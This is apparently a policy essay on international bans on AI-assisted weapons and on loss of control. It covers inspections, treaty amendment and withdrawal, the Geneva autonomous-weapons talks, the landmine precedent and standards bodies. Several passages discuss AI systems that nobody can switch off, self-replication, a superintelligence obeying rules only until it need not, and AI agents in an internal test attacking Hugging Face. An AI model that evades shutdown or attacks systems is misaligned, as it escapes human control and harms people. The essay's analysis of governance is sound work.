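Redactions are harder to judge. If an assessor finds that a model gives accurate help with one stage of making a pathogen, nobody should publish the details, so the company blacks them out. But a foreign government reading the report cannot tell whether the missing paragraph described a dangerous method or something embarrassing to the company. An accord would solve this by requiring that the full report go to a national authority or an international inspectorate, which would decide what to publish instead of the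 company.

Models change so fast that if a report comes out three months late, customers may already be using a newer one. A short delay can be justified for the weapons ban, since it gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The case for delay is weaker for loss of control, because other companies may be running systems with the same fault.

Other governments may also distrust the assessors. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to trust a non-profit or institute from the other country to assess that country's companies. An accord could give assessors from both countries the same access, but a Chinese inspector with an employee's access to Anthropic's systems would be well placed to copy them. MIRI acknowledges that its verification scheme risks leaking sensitive information.

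An international inspectorate would also struggle to hire the right people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate might have to borrow assessors from non-profits and national institutes, at least in its first years. METR's presence at both companies suggests that there are few trusted organisations.

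### The argument over the nuclear model

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have cited the IAEA as a possible model for AI, according to Lawfare. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited it as an example. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, presents the best-developed objection, based on three differences between nuclear technology and AI.

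AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Less than a tenth of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, so governments could restrict nuclear technology without disrupting most of the economy. AI also lacks an ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that states can keep from one another. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of advanced ones into China, and the few companies that dominate chip production will not dominate it forever. Finally, the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one transforms its position.

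The commentary describes nuclear control as essentially an export cartel, which can work only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It proposes standards bodies as a better model, such as those for civil aviation and telecommunications.

A War on the Rocks essay adds that armies guard nuclear weapons and design them so that nobody can use them without authorisation, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. It argues that if models become as dangerous as some experts expect, companies will have to guard them far more carefully, but it doubts whether that is possible once models have spread.

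Much of this is right, and supporters of inspections concede a good deal of it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an inspector can check whether sarin is present, but has to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous. They would create a new organisation rather than have the IAEA take on AI. They would model it on the OPCW, which already deals with a large civilian industry, and its technology on the network of 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests.

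An inspectorate does not have to find every chip to make secret frontier training runs difficult. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips, but a run of that size needs thousands, in places with a great deal of electricity. The present concentration of chip-making is temporary, which is a reason to start monitoring soon, since chips that nobody recorded when they were made will be much harder to find later. The gradual value of chips does not rule out a limit either, just as governments set a legal alcohol limit for drivers even though alcohol impairs them gradually.

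The objection holds for finished models, which people can copy unseen, so the nuclear approach does very little to help enforce a ban on weapons assistance once a model has spread. It is more useful for preventing loss of control, provided that dangerous systems still need large data centres. A column in The Indian Express similarly proposes IAEA-style verification through compute monitoring for only the most capable systems, with national law and incident reporting for the rest.

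### Changing the annexes without reopening the treaty

Inspections are useful only if the definitions behind them still describe the danger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons largely still hold, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Formal amendment is much too slow to keep the definitions current. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, and governments then have to ratify any amendment that passes. Technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler procedure. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, it counts as approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, the matter goes to a conference.

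Even that route took about 20 months for the Novichok agents, from the first proposal until the new lists took effect. If a dangerous AI capability doubled every four months, as in the previous section's illustration, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

Review conferences are less frequent still. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. ChatGPT came out less than five years ago. The Indian Express column describes similar delays in talks on cyber conflict, where a UN group that first met in 2004 did not produce its 11 voluntary norms until 2015.

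Drafters can avoid some delay by keeping the details out of the main text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections for each country to work out separately with the IAEA. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this precedent. It includes numerical limits to make the idea more concrete, but says they would plausibly not be in the final treaty.

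The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on substances it already covers. The decision takes effect after six months and binds all parties, including those that voted against it. This procedure would suit an AI accord's thresholds well, because no single government could block an update.

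Six months may still be too long to wait before replacing test questions, because developers can train their models to pass the tests. A scientific panel could replace the questions itself. It is harder to decide whether the panel should also have power over companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. This would be fast and would leave the decision to people who understand the evidence, but it would also let scientists stop a project that a government considers vital to its security.

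Finke expects governments to resist this, because they might weigh the risks differently from the experts or be less cautious. Robert Trager (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now and proposes a standing body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Those boards have influence because national regulators adopt what they recommend, but a government can ignore the standards.

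As a middle course, the panel could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the parties confirmed it by a two-thirds vote. Loosening a threshold would need the vote first. The panel could then respond to a new danger before the diplomats met, and a government that thought the panel had overreacted would lose three months at most. The largest developers would object, because three months is a long time in AI, but a delay of that length is considerably easier to recover from than a threshold that stays too high for a year.

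### Ending the accord, or leaving it

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* addresses when the limits should end, which most proposals neglect. Finke assumes an accord between NATO members and China that caps training compute. The cap is meant to gain time until AI is safer, so it needs what Finke calls a relaxation condition, an event that allows the parties to raise the limit. None of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveys specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly provide for states that want to leave before then.

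Every possible condition for ending the limits has a flaw. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI incidents would be some evidence of safety, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A council of experts could judge progress more accurately but would raise the sovereignty problem. Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions and propose them to the parties. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the accord by two years or end it.

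This design fits a compute cap better than it fits the two bans. A cap is a proxy for danger, and it does more harm if it stays in place after the danger has passed. A ban on using AI to help terrorists make nerve agent doesn't need to expire. Finke also thinks that restrictions based directly on dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need relaxation conditions if drafters could define the capabilities well enough. An accord could therefore make the bans permanent and put an expiry date only on the compute limits that help enforce them.

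Withdrawal is a more serious problem for a red line. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, usually with three to twelve months' notice. The party itself judges whether such events have occurred. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice ran out, and withdrew again in 2003. Many states have never recognised the second withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

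Leaving out an exit clause would not necessarily bind governments more tightly. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without one can generally leave only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all parties consent. A government that feared a rival's AI might break the accord instead, or refuse to sign it.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far. If a country outside the accord began building one, the parties would have time to leave and respond before it was ready. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every state that could develop frontier AI had joined.

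Four months' notice of withdrawal is reasonable for a compute cap but short for a ban on systems that nobody can stop. A party could buy chips, hire researchers and prepare the code during the notice period, then lawfully start training such a system the day after it ended. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and keeps a party bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. An AI accord could adopt both rules and keep inspectors in the departing state's data centres until its withdrawal takes effect.

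A state that left the accord would still have to obey the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on helping anyone obtain chemical weapons, and Resolution 1540's rules on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But no other treaty would forbid it to run an AI system that it could not switch off.

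## The case for a short list of bans, and the objections to it

Inspections, annexes and notice periods are a lot of machinery to build around two promises, and governments will build it only if they think the promises are worth making. Supporters of red lines argue roughly as follows:

1. Some things that AI could do would be bad for every government.
2. Even rival governments can therefore agree to forbid them.
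3. Drafters can word the bans clearly enough for people to follow them.
4. An agreed ban changes behaviour, even if enforcement is weak or some powerful countries stay out.

Most sceptics accept some of these claims and reject others.

### Outcomes that no government wants

An engineered pandemic would spread across borders, and an AI system that nobody could stop would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its neighbours. Governments have acted on this kind of shared interest before. In 2004 the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted unanimously for Resolution 1540 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

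However, all three had nuclear weapons, which the resolution did not cover. A government can want to keep these weapons from everyone else and still want AI to help its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union presumably would have in the 1970s. The claim that an outcome is bad for every government therefore holds better for terrorism and runaway AI systems than for state weapons programmes.

Some critics doubt that AI needs special treatment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes. The writers see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. But they accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous,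 which is all the argument for a ban requires. Modest remedies make more sense for weapons, which many laws already cover, than for a system nobody can stop, which no treaty addresses.

The bigger weakness is that governments share an interest in preventing a runaway system, but an accord has to ban activities that could lead to one. A country that lets AI run its research with little supervision may get better medicines, weapons and software than a more careful neighbour until something goes wrong. A ban on such research would require some governments to give up much more than others.

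### Whether rivals can agree

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated bans on biological weapons and on most nuclear tests while each was preparing for war with the other. Lewis, who is sceptical about an agreement on AI and biological weapons, thinks those treaties depended on a shared fear of war. Leaders in both countries remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made them fear a nuclear one. Lewis sees no such shared fear of AI today. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear.

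Lewis also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis says that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. China could do the same with a compute threshold by proposing one just above what its own developers can afford.

Lewis wrote in August 2026, before the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue. The Indian Express reports that at the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that humanity could lose control of its future. But that summer's AI incidents killed nobody, so they are unlikely to have frightened leaders as the Cuban crisis did. If countries need a scare on that scale before they agree, they may agree only after the kind of event the accord was meant to prevent.

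A simple model shows how much trust an agreement needs. The values below are invented and measure how good each result is for one government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This government goes ahead | 8 | 4 |

Holding back is the better choice if the government thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. (If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and going ahead is worth 4 + 4p.) If being left behind would be a disaster worth −10 instead of 0, the government needs to be more than 87.5% sure. If going ahead alone were worth 12 instead of 8, going ahead would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

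Game theorists call the situation in the table a stag hunt, and the version in which cheating is always the better choice a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument about red lines is about which of these games AI resembles. Babic and Wong (2026) call the "AI race" a misnomer and complain about how often people describe AI as a zero-sum contest. The stag hunt seems right for a system that nobody can stop, since there is no benefit in being first to build one. For AI that merely speeds up research, many officials believe that cheating would bring the payoff of 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

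The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a conditional slowdown at the frontier, which it calls the thoughtful version of a pause, would make restraint depend on trust. Governments lack that trust, it argues, because they increasingly link AI with survival and military advantage. Washington would not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Verification would help by raising each side's estimate of the other's honesty. A short list of bans would also restrict less than a slowdown, so misplaced trust would do less harm.

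The American position looks like a more immediate obstacle. When Michael Kratsios, speaking at the Security Council, rejected centralised international control of AI, supporters of red lines could answer that they were not asking for it, since each government could pass the bans into its own law. That answer would be convincing if the United States objected only to central control, but two months later American diplomats resisted binding rules in talks where nobody was proposing a central authority.

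### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began meeting in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to negotiate rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

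The parties had more to work with than in earlier years. On 4 September their expert group had agreed on a working description of the weapons, though not a legal definition, and on measures such as limiting the area and duration of an attack. It had also agreed that responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had reaffirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports.

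On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine countries abstained, including China. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* called China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

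Three plans were under consideration when the conference opened. One came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
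| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An "instrument" whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American government argued that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it easily as the technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

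On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers speak, including the European Union and campaign groups. This blocked the agenda, so the delegates moved to closed, informal meetings. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how well the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan at first. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody present could really explain.

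During the night the supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal several times. They first offered a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which would presumably be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding "elements". At around two in the morning the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

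The adopted mandate lets the experts recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, but they too must decide by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador, however, said "Diplomats are very slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

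Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The same article lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some of these countries may have changed position during the week, or may have been content to let Russia object for them.

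Russia's veto worked so well because Russia was willing to accept having no text. It lost nothing when the majority made concessions, and it had no reason to offer any in return. Consensus rules favour whichever party minds failure least, and a General Assembly vote removes that advantage. But a resolution does not bind the governments that voted against it, and in October those included two of the main developers of the weapons.

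Even so, consensus can produce a ban, as it did in 1995, when the same forum banned blinding lasers under the same rule. Few armies had them at the time. The forum has not banned a weapon since (its 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions). An AI accord might get through a consensus forum if it banned only what no powerful government was doing or planning to do. That could include running an AI system nobody can stop, but not automating AI research.

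### Clear words or convenient ones

The CCW talks in Geneva are also the best recent evidence on deliberate ambiguity, in which negotiators choose words that each side can read in its own way. In 2021 the parties told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A speaker in the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this "a carefully crafted formula". The task is now to elaborate the instrument. Progress has been slow but real, and it might have stopped in 2021 if the parties had insisted on settling the legal status first.

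Others think this kind of formula mainly serves governments that want no rules. In an editorial titled "From 'constructive ambiguity' to unambiguous destruction" in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9*, Acheson (2021) blamed the "tyranny of consensus" for the failure of that year's talks. Austria has warned that adopting a low-quality definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group needed both quality and consensus and could achieve both.

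Governments lose time if they leave open whether a text will be binding, but if they leave open what it forbids, the ban itself may fail. Two governments might sign an accord against "loss of control", one taking it to mean a runaway system and the other any serious failure to direct a model. After another attack like the one on Hugging Face, the second would accuse the first of a breach. The first would reply, truthfully, that it had never promised to prevent such a thing, and neither would trust the accord much afterwards.

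Governments do not need to settle every borderline case to avoid this. The Geneva experts' description excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Commanders will disagree about what counts as "specific", but they can classify most weapons. Russia and the United States both accepted that description, though it committed them to very little. Their GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, came with the reservation that no part had consensus until the whole text did. It may be easier to write a clear description than to get governments to prohibit what it describes.

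### The landmine treaty

Campaigners often respond to a deadlock like the one in Geneva by pointing to the example of anti-personnel landmines. When the CCW's previous review conference ended in 2021 without an agreement to negotiate, UNA-UK already saw similarities to the conditions that had led to the landmine treaty.

In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Their definition covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so an army could keep a mine by claiming it had another main purpose. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW and sign it by the end of the following year. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea,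 and did not sign when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa.

The Ottawa treaty covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Its drafters were able to drop the word "primarily" from this definition because they did not need every state's consent.

Russia, China, India and the United States have never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. About 160 states are members, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. About 40 of the more than 50 countries that once produced the mines stopped, including Egypt and Israel, which are not members. International trade in the mines nearly disappeared. The United States used almost none for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

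It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, and its army had other ways to defend a position. The public campaign behind the treaty probably also influenced American policy directly. Still, Egypt and Israel had no legal duty to stop production, and a weapon is harder to sell when most of the world has banned it.

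The landmine ban has held up badly under pressure. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The United States agreed in 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, and ThePrint attributes their withdrawals to Russian threats. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a ban can influence outsiders who do not badly need the weapon, but not that it can restrain a government that feels endangered. Many officials in Washington and Beijing would put AI in the second category.

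Campaigners could also shame the armies that used mines because journalists could photograph the evidence, but nobody can photograph a model on a government server. Each mine that a member does not lay spares someone, whatever other countries do, whereas one runaway system or engineered pandemic from any country could harm everyone.

For such shared dangers, a treaty's value depends on how much of the risk its members control. Suppose 20 AI developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), and a treaty reduces this chance to zero for every developer it covers.

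| Developers outside the treaty | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| All 20 (no treaty) | 33% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 2 | 4% |

A treaty removes most of the danger if only two of the 20 developers stay out, but it barely helps if 16 of them are in the United States and China and neither country joins. The landmine treaty is therefore a good model for an AI accord only if countries outside the accord also change their behaviour, or join later.

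Supporters of weak norms can also point to talks on cyber conflict. The 11 voluntary norms of 2015 survived a breakdown in those talks two years later, and in 2021 a Russian-sponsored group and an American-backed one both reaffirmed them. According to the Indian Express column, norms without enforcement still build habits of consultation and a common language. Those are useful, particularly in a crisis, but they don't necessarily mean fewer attacks.

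### Ban superintelligence itself

Some of the people most worried about AI think a short list of bans is far too weak. They argue that requiring AI to obey a shutdown command, or forbidding it to copy itself, regulates something that should not exist. A superintelligence could follow every rule until it no longer needed to, and after that the rules would not constrain it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. MIRI's draft agreement and the bill by Sanders and Casar have the same aim.

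This position gives more weight to irreversibility than the short list does. If people cannot correct a mistake, testing finished systems is a bad way to discover one. But a ban on superintelligence needs a threshold, and the available ones are either too vague to apply or so low that they cover ordinary products. The United States and China would also have to give up much more than under the short list. In stag hunt terms, a government might see more value in going ahead alone, since a technology worth banning everywhere sounds like one worth having first. Advocates answer that nobody would have control of a superintelligence, because it would not obey its makers. If governments came to believe that, they would have as much reason to accept the larger ban as the short list.

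### Standards and resilience

Trager (2026) thinks governments should focus on standards, because a new standards body could start work within months. The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts the countries that fail on public lists. Banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries because they fear fines and losing access to dollars. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards.

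An AI body of this kind would check laws, which are public, instead of models, which are not. It could update its standards quickly, as FATF did within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members could refuse to trade in AI with countries that failed to meet the standards. For example, the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager expects the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

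The proposal is only partly an alternative to red lines. Trager's standards could require countries to ban models that pose serious biological risks and to make sure that people can halt AI systems that build their own successors, but someone would still have to define both requirements. The comparison with FATF also makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. FATF has blacklisted countries like North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and much of its power comes from the importance of the dollar. An AI body would need to put pressure on the United States, and could not rely on American power to do so.

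Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for entirely different priorities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, in which case keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands cannot be the main plan. They want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part. They note that some of the AI industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they share the view of many AI chief executives that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle.

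This argument is strong for weapons. Once someone has published a model that can help make a pathogen, no ban can recall it, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can still screen their orders, and health services can detect outbreaks sooner. Those measures also work against an attacker who never used AI. Resilience helps less against a runaway system, because nobody knows what society would have to withstand. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. A few bans are also compatible with a portfolio of defences.

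### Middle powers first

Others want countries to act without waiting for the United States and China. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to work with EU members. Together they would open their markets only to AI companies that accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They would also pool their research institutes and agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr expect this to be difficult but think it could push both powers towards stronger safeguards.

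The plan has an advantage over the landmine treaty because outsiders that ignored its rules would lose business. A company that wanted customers in Tokyo, Delhi and Berlin would have to follow the rules even if the United States had not signed. But the members would have to stay united, and an American government that disliked the rules could threaten them with tariffs one at a time. Open-weight models would also still reach their citizens. The Indian Express column adds that an arrangement without China would become a Western club and invite a rival bloc with its own standards, so the middle powers should build something that both the United States and China can join later.

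Market access is also better suited to regulating products than to regulating what companies do in private. OpenAI was running an internal test of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about models on sale in Japan or Germany would not have applied to them. To cover such tests, the middle powers would have to make access depend on how a company runs all its AI systems, including the ones it never sells.
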